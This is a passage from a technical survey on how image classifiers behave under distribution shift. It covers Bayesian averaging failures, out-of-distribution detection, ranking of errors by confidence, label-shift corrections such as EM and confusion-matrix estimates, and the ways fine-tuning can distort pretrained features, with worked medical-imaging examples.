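In the toy model of a darker stain, several pairs of weights fitted the source data equally well but disagreed about the new stain, so averaging their predictions lowered the network's confidence. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) shows that weights that the data doesn't determine can also make predictions much less accurate.

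They sampled weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that approximates the posterior closely, and averaged the resulting predictions. They compared this Bayesian average with ordinary training, which finds a single set of weights at a peak of the posterior. The Bayesian average was more than five percentage points more accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, but on the most heavily pixelated ones it scored 44%, compared with 69% for ordinary training.

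Their explanation is easiest to follow with handwritten digits. In MNIST, the corner pixels are black in every training image, which means their value is zero. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results. A corner pixel adds zero whatever its weight is, so the weight has no effect on predictions about the training data. The posterior for that weight is therefore the same as the prior, usually a bell curve centred on zero, and each sampled network has random weights on its corner pixels.

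This is harmless while the corners stay black. But suppose fog raises 100 corner pixels to a brightness of 0.5, and the prior has a standard deviation of 0.3. Each pixel then adds a random amount of typical size 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the unit's total. These amounts are independent, so their sum has a typical size of 0.15 × √100 = 1.5. If the digit itself contributes about 1, the random part is larger than the signal, and the same happens in every unit of the layer.

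Averaging many sampled networks does not remove the error. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its total input is negative and passes the total on when it is positive, so random pushes in both directions raise the average output instead of cancelling. In ordinary training, the prior acts as a penalty on large weights. The weights on corner pixels don't affect how well the network fits the training data, so the penalty shrinks them to about zero and the network ignores fog in those pixels.

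Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever the training inputs obey a fixed linear relation, not only when some pixels are always black. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness, for instance, training determines only the sum of their weights. The difference between the weights stays random and affects the output once noise makes the pixels differ. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter across the whole image, so no weight is tied to one part of it, but fixed linear relations between the pixels in each small region cause the same problem.

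This fits their results. Noise breaks such relations and was especially harmful on the CIFAR-10 photographs, whereas the Bayesian networks did relatively well on rotated or shifted digits. On digits with added fog, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble kept its accuracy above 90%. Ensembles avoid the problem because each member is an ordinarily trained network whose undetermined weights are close to zero.

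Defenders of the Bayesian approach can change the prior. Izmailov and colleagues propose one that gives the first layer's weights little freedom in directions where the training images hardly vary. Along each principal direction of the data, the prior variance is

α × (variance of the training inputs in that direction) + ε

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. The weights for an always-black pixel then stay close to zero in every sample. This prior uses the training images but not their labels. With it, the Bayesian networks were competitive with ensembles in most tests, though they still did worse than a single ordinary network on photographs with altered contrast. For one network on handwritten digits the new prior alone helped little, and the researchers added another that constrains the sum of the weights. All their own experiments used small networks, because even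 these took hours on eight processors.

Better uncertainty estimates could not have made up for the Bayesian network's loss of accuracy on pixelated photographs. Even if it had ranked all its correct answers above its wrong ones, it could have answered only 44% of the photographs without error, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier's probabilities measure only its uncertainty among the classes it was trained on, and training doesn't optimize it to detect inputs from outside the training distribution.

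One experiment tested whether a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks could recognise dogs as foreign. The experiment scored each image by the distance from its features to the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction. A larger distance was supposed to mean a more foreign image.

The AUROC, also called the AUC, measures how well such a score separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a random foreign image scores higher than a random familiar one. If two dogs have distances of 3 and 7, and two cats have distances of 2 and 5, the dog has the larger distance in three of the four possible dog-cat pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. In the experiment it was 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the score hardly separated dogs from the network's own classes.

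A network can tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks by their fur and legs, which dogs also have. It never had to learn what makes a cat different from a dog, so the two had similar features. The network computes its probabilities from these features, so its confidence can't separate cats from dogs where their features overlap.

Li and colleagues found similar problems in 14 networks trained on ImageNet. A threshold on confidence, or on a similar score, that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of foreign ones. Familiar images could also be mistaken for foreign ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network is right to divide its probability among them. The scores separated these photographs from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

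The usual remedies did not solve the problem. Epistemic uncertainty is measured by how much plausible sets of weights disagree, and this disagreement shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, only one set of weights would remain plausible, so there would be no disagreement even about a picture of a dog. In an experiment with a Laplace approximation, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the researchers added training data.

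Detection of foreign images improved slowly as networks grew larger. To find the best result that any score based on a network's features could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of images labelled as familiar or foreign. Even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC. Another remedy, training the network to give uncertain predictions on a sample of outliers, reduced its accuracy on covariate shifts by more than 10%.

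In an earlier study, *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) found a similar result with hospital records. They trained networks on two American collections of intensive-care records, with 21,139 and 38,072 stays, to predict which patients would die in hospital. They then multiplied one measurement by up to 10,000 to simulate extreme data corruption. Most of the uncertainty methods became more confident on the altered records, so the AUROC for detecting those records fell far below 0.5. A very large input tends to produce a very large logit, and softmax turns that into a probability close to 0 or 1.

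Ulmer and colleagues also left some groups of patients out of training, such as those with epilepsy or kidney failure, and tested whether the networks' uncertainty would identify them. It identified only the newborns, whose measurements differed most from those of the other patients.

### Ranking errors instead of detecting foreign inputs

Like Oh and colleagues, advocates of fixed weights want a system to flag a patch in an unfamiliar stain only if the network misclassifies it. They argue that abstention therefore depends on how reliably the network gives errors lower confidence than correct predictions, and doesn't require it to detect foreign inputs. Li and colleagues partly agree, writing that for images from a different hospital, people may prefer a model that handles the change to one that merely flags it.

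In one of their own tests, they took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another and gave it sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI. The scores failed to flag over 95% of the new pairs as foreign. But SNLI has the same task as the training data, so the model may have judged many of the unflagged pairs correctly.

The reply does not work for unseen classes. A network with no class for dogs is wrong about every dog, so if it can't tell dogs from cats, it can't be less confident in those errors than in its correct answers about cats. For the tumour classifier, the reply covers new stains and scanners but not a kind of lesion that fits neither of its labels.

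It takes an experiment to find out whether a classifier's confidence still ranks wrong answers below right ones under covariate shift. The measure of this ranking here is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. People who build classifiers seldom measure this directly, according to *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025), although abstention depends on it.

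The best evidence for relying on a classifier's uncertainty is that confidence can rank errors fairly well even when it is badly calibrated. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) tested 14 networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Under noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 points. Across all corruptions, though, softmax confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.835. Part of this may come from mixing mild and severe corruptions, since mildly corrupted images have both higher confidence and higher accuracy. Confidence may therefore rank errors less well at a hospital whose slides all have the same shift.

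The same paper also tested whether a network's errors can be detected by checking if its answer changes when the image is altered slightly. On its own, this signal ranked errors about as well as confidence did (AUROC 0.828). Combining the two raised the AUROC under noise by 0.13, but only when the researchers chose the combination using labelled images with the same corruption.

With a method from Garg and colleagues, confidence also gave a usable estimate of how far overall accuracy had fallen. If a classifier is right on 90% of source images, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of those images exceed, such as 0.70. If only 75% of images in the new domain exceed 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 75%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, these estimates were off by 4.9 points on average, compared with 9.1 points when the average confidence was used as the estimate. The method would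 still miss the errors on the dark-nucleus patches.

### Large pretrained networks under heavy shift

Rabanser and Papernot measured a wider gap from a perfect ranking as the corruption of CIFAR-10 photographs increased. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 networks with frozen weights, 15 of them pretrained, on four satellite-image datasets. They trained only a new final layer on clean images, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five strengths.

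Almost every network became overconfident, and more so as the corruption got stronger. Lehmann and colleagues measured ranking by taking the selective risk at every level of coverage, subtracting the risk under a perfect ranking, and averaging the differences. The result is zero for a perfect ranking and −a ln a for a random ranking with accuracy a, which gives a rough standard of comparison.

| Condition | Average accuracy | Excess risk, measured | Excess risk, random ranking |
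|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 84% | 3.8 points | 14.6 points |
| Cloud, strength 3 | 34% | 18.7 points | 36.7 points |
| Cloud, strength 5 | 15% | 20.1 points | 28.5 points |

The last column is approximate because it applies the average accuracy to every network and dataset. On clean images, the excess risk was about a quarter of what a random ranking would give. That fraction rose to about half under medium cloud and about 70% under the heaviest cloud. So confidence still carried some information about errors under cloud, but much less than on clean images.

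Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstention cannot avoid the confident errors. They also report that declining the least confident 10% of answers eventually brought no gain in accuracy. That test can show only a small gain when accuracy is low, because a network that is right 15% of the time can reach at most 16.7% by declining a tenth of its answers. The heaviest cloud also covers the whole image, so in some cases nobody could recover the label. A good classifier would still have low confidence on such images, but these classifiers did not, and their calibration errors ranged from 32 to 82 points.

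Networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images were no more accurate on clean images than those pretrained on everyday photographs, and they were more overconfident under every corruption at every strength. Under medium cloud, their calibration error was 40.0 points, compared with 24.1 for the networks pretrained on photographs. One possible reason is that the satellite networks' features changed less when the images got worse, so the final layer's confidence fell less. The evidence for this is only a correlation, and one satellite network, Panopticon, had stable features but was the least overconfident of all.

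Temperature scaling on clean images left the satellite group's error almost unchanged, at 40.3 points. Averaging five separately trained final layers helped somewhat, but less than full ensembles did in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues. This may be because all five layers used the same frozen features. Using a Gaussian process as a Bayesian final layer roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 3.6 to 10.8 points. An operator also can't use clean images to choose the network that will be best calibrated under cloud, because the networks' calibration rankings in the two conditions were almost unrelated.

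*ViLU* (2025) also found weak ranking when it tested CLIP, a large network that can classify images by matching them with text, on 13 datasets without training it on any of them. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, CLIP was right 35.8% of the time, and the standard confidence score ranked its errors with an AUROC of 0.641. A Bayesian score reached 0.743. How well both scores separated right from wrong answers closely followed CLIP's accuracy across the datasets, and was worst where CLIP made the most mistakes.

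### New varieties of a known class

Blur and cloud degrade an image. A new hospital may instead send clear slides of a rare carcinoma that was not in the training set but should still be labelled "tumour".

In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) tested this kind of shift with photographs. They trained networks to recognise broad categories, such as orders of animals and plants, from some of each category's subtypes. They then tested the networks on other subtypes of the same categories. The table shows the results for a 50-layer network. The last column shows the average loss of confidence when image corruption reduced accuracy as much as the new subtypes did.

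| Dataset | Accuracy, familiar subtypes | Accuracy, new subtypes | Confidence, familiar subtypes | Confidence, new subtypes | Loss of confidence under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ImageNet categories | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% | 18.6 points |
| 17 categories of living things | 89.2% | 56.8% | 93.4% | 84.4% | 19.0 points |
| 26 categories of objects | 84.0% | 45.3% | 88.1% | 71.8% | 23.1 points |
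| 25 orders of species | 76.2% | 63.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% | 8.3 points |

On the ImageNet categories, accuracy fell by 30 points and confidence by only 11. Corruption that lowered accuracy by the same amount lowered confidence by almost 19 points. Confidence fell much more for poor images than for unfamiliar content, so tests on corrupted photographs may overstate how well confidence tracks accuracy. Networks of four other designs also lost far more accuracy than confidence.

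Variety in the training data limited the loss of accuracy. The species networks were trained on 3,427 species in 25 orders and lost 13 points of accuracy on new species, whereas the networks for living things were trained on two subtypes per category and lost 32 points. But even the species networks' confidence fell by less than a third as much as their accuracy.

The networks' confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling by 0.15 to 0.18 on most datasets and by 0.05 on the species dataset. Recalibrating the networks on familiar subtypes reduced the calibration gap without closing it, and recalibration can do little to improve the separation. Su and colleagues trained their main networks from scratch, which may exaggerate the problem. Starting from a pretrained network reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

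### Using more of what the fixed network computes

A fixed network's features contain information that its confidence leaves out, and using that information may improve the ranking. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that softmax confidence reduces hundreds of features to a single number. In one network with 768 features, a small change in any of 767 independent directions barely affects the confidence.

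Their method, CANARY, looks for unusual values in feature directions that have little effect on confidence. It first removes the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, because these mainly distinguish the classes and the confidence already reflects them. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles relative to correctly classified validation images, then combines them. The method leaves the weights unchanged and requires no data from the new domain.

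Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five ImageNet networks, in 385 combinations of network and shift. It ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone in 382 of them, and in the other three it did worse by no more than the random variation between runs. The largest gains came on natural shifts, such as collections of unusually difficult photographs. Shin and Kim also report that feature-based methods designed to detect foreign inputs generally ranked errors worse than plain softmax confidence did. This supports the advocates' claim that detecting foreign inputs and ranking errors are different tasks.

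The improvement is small where confidence already ranks errors well. For two versions of the same network, the AUROC rose by 0.0042 and 0.0008, and the larger gain went to the version whose confidence ranked errors less well. Both gains are much smaller than the losses of 0.15 or more that Su and colleagues measured on new subtypes, although the tests are not directly comparable.

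## When only class frequencies change: correct the probabilities or retrain?

CANARY changes the order in which a hospital trusts a network's answers, but not the answers themselves. If the new hospital differs from the old ones only in how common each class is, the operator can also calculate what the probabilities should be. This is called label shift, and it is where keeping the weights fixed works best. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on finding early tumours in the oesophagus, mentions mundane reasons why a disease's frequency can change, such as how patients were selected and the season.

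### Replacing the old frequencies

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of class y for an input x in the source domain is

p_old(y|x) = p(x|y) × p_old(y) / p_old(x)

In the target domain p(x|y) is the same, and the other terms are new:

p_new(y|x) = p(x|y) × p_new(y) / p_new(x)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes p(x|y), which would be very hard to calculate for an image:

p_new(y|x) = p_old(y|x) × [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] × [p_old(x) / p_new(x)]

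The last factor is the same for every class, so the operator can ignore it. The operator then multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, and divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1.

Suppose 10% of the patients in the training data had a disease, and a clinic where 50% have it starts to use the classifier. For one patient, the classifier gives disease a probability of 0.30. The two products are

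disease: 0.30 × 0.50/0.10 = 1.50

healthy: 0.70 × 0.50/0.90 = 0.39

Their sum is 1.89, so the corrected probability of disease is 1.50/1.89, or 0.79. The decision flips from "healthy" to "disease".

Multiplying a probability by a constant before normalising is the same as adding the constant's logarithm to that class's logit. So if the classifier's probabilities were right in the source domain, the ideal classifier for the clinic is the old one with a constant added to each class's logit. In the example, the disease logit rises by 2.2 relative to the healthy logit for every patient. The classifier still ranks patients in the same order, and the correction changes only the point at which it starts to answer "disease". Retraining would have to adjust a whole network to produce the same shift.

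Sometimes the operator knows the new frequencies without labelling any data. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) gives the example of a country that has records of how common each subtype of a disease is, but never measured the diagnostic markers that the classifier uses. Those records are enough to correct the classifier's probabilities but can't be used to retrain it.

Heiser and colleagues also describe a method for operators who don't know which type of shift they face. Like the Bayes correction, it multiplies each class's probabilities by a weight and normalises, but it sets the weights so that the corrected predictions average to the known class frequencies. They prove that this never raises the average cross-entropy loss, whatever the shift, if the frequencies are exactly right. In their experiments, the method often lowered the loss even when the frequencies were only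 roughly right. The guarantee doesn't extend to accuracy or to any particular patient's probability.

Label shift also affects conformal prediction, which is designed to produce sets of classes that contain the true class at a chosen rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, found that the sets fell short of that rate when class frequencies changed. To correct this, they weighted each labelled source example by the same ratio, its class's new frequency divided by its old one. With frequencies estimated from unlabelled data, the sets came close to the chosen rate again.

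A coverage guarantee for each class separately needs no such correction, because label shift does not change how scores are distributed within a class (*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, 2026). If the prediction sets include "tumour" for 90% of tumours in the source data, they will also include it for 90% of tumours at the new hospital, however rare tumours are there.

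### Estimating unknown frequencies

Usually nobody knows the new frequencies. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate them from unlabelled cases with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when some of the data is missing. Here the missing data is the labels. Starting from the source frequencies, the method repeats two steps:

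1. Correct every case's probabilities, using the current estimate of the new frequencies.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over all the cases, and take the result as the new estimate.

Suppose the clinic has ten patients. The classifier, trained on patients of whom 10% had the disease, gives five of them a probability of 0.30 and the other five 0.05.

| Round | Frequency assumed | Patients scored 0.30 | Patients scored 0.05 | New estimate |
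|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.271 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.369 |
| Limit | 0.775 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.775 |

The estimate rises because these patients' scores are higher than expected if only 10% were ill. Each higher estimate raises the corrected probabilities, which raises the next estimate, until the estimate stops changing at 0.775, the frequency that makes the ten patients' data most probable. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a lower peak of the likelihood. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) later ruled this out in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* by proving that the likelihood is concave, so any peak the method reaches is the highest.

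Ten patients are far too few to act on. The data is about nine times as probable if 77.5% of patients are ill as if 10% are. The likelihood-ratio test that Saerens and colleagues recommend compares twice the logarithm of that ratio, 4.46, with a threshold of 3.84 for significance at the 5% level and 6.63 at the 1% level. This is some evidence that the frequency has changed, but the same test would accept any frequency from about 14% to 100%, and that range is rough for so small a sample. The corrected classifier would call all ten patients healthy if the frequency were 14% and all ten ill if it were 77.5%. With 1,000 patients scored in the same proportions, the range would narrow to between 71% and 84%.

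Saerens and colleagues reported that shrinking the new dataset from 1,000 cases to 100 hardly affected their estimates. But they averaged the estimates over ten runs, which doesn't show how far off a single estimate can be, and a clinic has only one sample. They also advise correcting only when the test finds a significant change in class frequencies, because a needless correction slightly lowered accuracy.

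### Counting the classifier's decisions

An older method uses only the labels that the classifier assigns. The operator uses labelled source data to measure how often the classifier gives each label to examples of each class, and records these rates in a confusion matrix. The rates do not change under label shift, because the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

Suppose the tumour classifier gives the label "tumour" to 80% of tumour patches and 20% of normal ones. If a share q of the new hospital's patches are tumour, the share that get this label is

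0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

If the classifier labels 44% of the patches "tumour", then q = 0.4. With more classes, the operator solves one such equation per class.

For any true value of q, the expected share of "tumour" labels is between 20% and 80%, but the share in a sample can fall outside that range by chance. If 9 patches out of 50 get the label, or 18%, the equation gives q = −0.03. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) gives an extreme example with the same rates, in which every case in the sample gets the first label and the estimated frequencies are 4/3 and −1/3. The rates in the matrix also come from a limited sample, which adds to the error. Sipka and colleagues found that impossible estimates were common in practice.

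One fix is to set negative values to zero. Sipka and colleagues instead search only among valid frequencies for those that make the classifier's observed labels most probable. They tested this on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which a few of the 1,000 classes supply most of the training images but every class has the same number of test images. Solving the equations directly cut the network's accuracy from 34.3% to 19.0%. Their search gave 33.6%, and a version that uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its labels gave 35.9%.

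No method can recover the class frequencies from unlabelled data if one class looks like a mixture of others. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) formally requires the input distributions of the classes to be linearly independent. For example, if patches of intermediate-grade tumour looked exactly like an even mixture of low-grade and high-grade patches, a hospital with only intermediate cases would produce the same unlabelled data as one with half low-grade and half high-grade cases.

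Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion-matrix method on three sets of medical records. They trained small networks on 50 cases from each of two classes, then tested them on data in which the first class made up 20%.

| Dataset | Frequency, EM | Frequency, confusion matrix | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
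| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

EM gave the better estimate on two of the three datasets, and correcting the probabilities with EM recovered most of the possible gain in accuracy on diabetes and liver disorders. But much of that gain may have come from giving the more common label more often. A classifier that gave every patient that label would be right 80% of the time, which is better than the corrected networks did on either of those datasets, even with the true frequencies.

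### Calibrating each class

EM averages the classifier's probabilities, so its estimate of the class frequencies is wrong if those averages are wrong. Suppose 10% of source patients have the disease, but the classifier gives source patients an average probability of 14%. At a clinic where nothing had changed, the first round would then estimate that 14% of patients have the disease, and later rounds could move the estimate further.

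Temperature scaling often leaves this kind of bias in place, because it has only one parameter for all the classes. Alexandari and colleagues therefore add a constant b for each class. If z is the logit of class i and T is the temperature, **bias-corrected temperature scaling** gives

p_i = exp(z_i/T + b_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T + b_j)

The operator chooses T and the constants to minimise the cross-entropy loss on held-out labelled source data. At the minimum, the average predicted probability of each class equals its share of the labels, which removes the bias on that sample.

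Alexandari and colleagues tested this with a network that sorted photographs of the retina into five grades of diabetic eye disease. They reduced the share of healthy eyes from 73% in the source data to 50% in the test data, then corrected the network's probabilities with EM. This raised accuracy by 2.2 points without calibration, 2.7 with temperature scaling and 4.6 with bias correction. Calibration used 1,500 labelled source images. On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, though, the two kinds of calibration raised accuracy by about the same amount.

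As a further safeguard, they set the old frequency of each class to the classifier's average probability on source data instead of counting labels. Even a biased classifier's estimate then stays the same when the class frequencies haven't changed. Sipka and colleagues also got their best results this way in most cases. However, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) found in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that counting labels gave better estimates, so an operator has reason to try both on source data with artificially changed frequencies.

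### Adapt or retrain?

Sipka and colleagues compared correcting a network's probabilities with retraining when the new class frequencies are known. They trained networks on balanced data and tested them on skewed data, or the reverse. Their retraining method was a new network trained on the same source images, sampled to match the new frequencies. The corrected accuracies below include bias-corrected calibration. Places365 is a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

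| Training and test data | Uncorrected | Corrected | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, balanced to skewed | 63.8% | 70.7% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-100, skewed to balanced | 31.7% | 34.5% | 22.4% |
| Places365, skewed to balanced | 25.2% | 33.5% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet, skewed to balanced | 34.3% | 37.5% | 30.0% |

Correcting the probabilities gave higher accuracy than retraining in every comparison and took almost no computation. Each retrained figure comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five or ten. Still, the smallest gap, 3.3 points in the first row, is more than four times the standard deviation of the corrected networks' accuracy.

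When the training data was skewed, retraining gave worse results than leaving the classifier unchanged. In the skewed CIFAR-100, the most common class has about 112 times as many images as the rarest. To match the class frequencies of a balanced test set, retraining has to show the network the few images of the rare classes repeatedly, and the network may memorise them.

The networks were retrained without labels from the target domain, so the comparison does not show whether a hospital should fine-tune on its own labelled slides. Under pure label shift, a few labels from the hospital would be useful mainly for estimating the new class frequencies. If 10 out of 100 randomly chosen patches contain tumour, the estimated frequency is 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.06, and the hospital can use that estimate in the correction. A large new set of labels would also give the network more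 examples of each class, and fine-tuning on it might then work better than the correction.

Estimating the frequencies from unlabelled images had mixed results. Calibration followed by EM worked well with networks trained on balanced data, raising accuracy on skewed test data from 63.8% to 69.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 58.2% to 82.6% on Places365. The true frequencies would have given 88.2% on Places365.

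On ImageNet-LT, the same procedure cut accuracy from 34.3% to 27.3%. Correcting with the true class frequencies raised accuracy to 37.4%, so the correction itself works. The calibration step caused the drop, since EM without it scored 34.6%. Bias-corrected scaling fits a separate constant for each of the 1,000 classes, and Sipka and colleagues suspect that these constants overfit the errors in the validation data. They conclude that this type of calibration is unreliable for networks trained on very uneven class frequencies. The restricted confusion-matrix search was safer on this dataset, scoring 35.9% with or without calibration.

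They also recommend considering sample size, since EM works slightly better with few unlabelled images and the restricted search with many. With extremely few images, they advise against estimating the frequencies at all. In a natural test with only 2,072 images, calibration and EM raised the accuracy of a classifier of 10,000 plant species from 38.0% to 41.4%, which suggests that EM can help even with a fairly small sample.

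### Methods from 2025 and 2026

In *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, Hu and Barria (2025) add imaginary cases to each class before averaging, which limits how far a small sample can move the estimate. In the clinic example, adding two to each class would lower the estimate from 0.775 to 0.59. Earlier methods of this kind set the number by hand or by a rule of thumb, whereas Hu and Barria's method learns a number for each class from the unlabelled data. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it reduced the error in the estimated frequencies by up to 40% compared with the best earlier methods.

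Another version, for data that arrives one case at a time, reduced the error by up to 12%. It updates the estimate after each case instead of going back over all of them, so it could run on a small device. The operator has to choose between an estimate that reacts quickly and one that is precise.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the new class frequencies by counting labels instead of averaging probabilities. They start with the most confident cases, whose labels are nearly all right if the classifier is good. They then go through the remaining cases in order of confidence, correct each case's probabilities with the frequencies counted so far, and add its top label to the count. This requires only the top label to be right after correction, not every probability to be accurate. In a test on CIFAR-10 with bias-corrected calibration and a moderate shift, its error was less than half that of EM.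 Without calibration, a confusion-matrix method did better than both.

But better estimates did not reliably give better classifiers. Under extreme shifts, correcting the probabilities raised accuracy slightly but sharply reduced average recall (the share of each class's cases that the classifier finds, averaged over the classes). Under milder shifts, accuracy did not change significantly. Zhang and colleagues explain that the correction makes the classifier less likely to predict a class that has become rare, so it raises fewer false alarms for that class but misses more real cases.

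That trade-off suits someone who wants the fewest errors, but not a hospital that especially wants to avoid missing tumours. The hospital can still use the corrected probabilities if it applies its own costs to them. In the first example of label shift, the correction lowers a patch's probability of tumour from 0.80 to 0.31. A rule that picks the more likely class would then label the patch normal, but with the costs used earlier for a missed tumour, a false alarm and a review, the hospital would send it to a pathologist.

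A language model that was never trained on a task has no source frequencies to divide by. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, substitute the average of the model's predictions on unlabelled development data. They tested this on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for whatever options the user supplies. When class frequencies changed, EM lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, and made no significant difference on three other datasets. These reductions are small compared with the model's calibration error before any shift, which was 27.9 points on hate speech, and recalibrating with labelled data helped far more.

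Other recent work loosens the assumption. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) lets class frequencies change differently in different subgroups, as long as each class still looks the same within a subgroup. For example, a disease might become more common only among older patients. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* extends EM to data that has undergone label shift and covariate shift one after the other.

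### When the appearance of a class changes too

The estimates can fail badly if a new stain or scanner changes how a class looks. For example, the earlier classifier labels 80% of tumour patches and 20% of normal ones "tumour". If 35% of patches are tumour at both the old hospitals and the new one, but a paler stain reduces those two rates to 50% and 10%, the classifier labels 24% of the new patches "tumour" (0.35 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.1). The confusion-matrix method still uses the old rates, so its estimate of the tumour share is (0.24 − 0.20)/0.6, or about 7%. Correcting for this false drop would lower a tumour probability of 0.80 to 0.35, and the classifier, which already misses half the tumour patches, would miss even more.

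Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) observed the same failure with real scanners in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*. They trained small networks to imitate large pathology models at telling dividing cells from lookalikes in breast tumours, then tested the networks on a scanner left out of the training. On one scanner, 35% of the cells were dividing, close to the share in the training data, but an 18-layer network labelled only 21% as dividing. EM, EM with bias-corrected calibration and a confusion-matrix method estimated that between 4% and 9% of the cells were dividing.

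The F1 score combines the share of dividing cells that the network finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Averaged over the three scanners, it fell from 0.725 without correction to between 0.52 and 0.55 with the three corrections. Bias-corrected calibration did not help because it removes bias on the source scanners, and the new bias came from the new scanner.

Gao and colleagues got better results with a correction of the same form that used different information. They added one constant to the small network's logit, choosing it so that the network's probabilities matched the large model's as closely as possible on unlabelled cells from the new scanner. F1 rose to 0.762, as high as with a threshold chosen using the new scanner's labels, and about 150 cells were enough to come within 0.005 of that score. The correction also still worked when they changed the share of dividing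 cells to 20% or 60%. It requires a large model that works on the new scanner, as the large models here mostly did.

Gao and colleagues also retrained the small network on unlabelled cells from the new scanner, using the large model's answers as labels, which brought F1 to 0.788. Adding the constant and recalculating the network's normalisation statistics, without changing any learned weights, had already brought it to 0.777.

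## What fine-tuning costs outside the new domain

The main objection to fine-tuning is that the new weights may do worse than the old ones on data unlike the fine-tuning set, including slides from the source hospitals. Gao and colleagues tested their retrained network on the scanner they had adapted it to, and Khan and colleagues tested their fine-tuned X-ray classifiers on more images from the same hospital. Such tests measure improvement in the target domain but can't detect worse performance elsewhere.

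This loss matters only if the hospital later classifies slides that differ from the ones it labelled for fine-tuning. Such a further shift could happen if the hospital shares the network with partner hospitals or replaces its scanner.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing. They attribute the damage from full fine-tuning to the new final layer's weights, which are usually random at the start. The large early corrections therefore change the features too, but only along input directions that the fine-tuning data covers. The final layer then learns to fit the changed features and does not suit the unchanged ones.

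They proved this for a network with two linear layers, which predicts a number instead of a class:

output = vᵀBx

Here x is the input, B turns it into features, and v is the final layer. With a squared-error loss, the slope with respect to B for one training example is

−2 (y − vᵀBx) v xᵀ

Every update to B is therefore a multiple of v xᵀ. If an input direction u is at right angles to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0 and fine-tuning never changes the features Bu.

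A model with two inputs and one feature shows the consequence. Its output is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has already found b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the model only needs to learn v = 2. In the fine-tuning data x₂ is always zero, perhaps because it measures a texture that none of the labelled patches has. Fine-tuning starts with v = 0 and takes very small steps.

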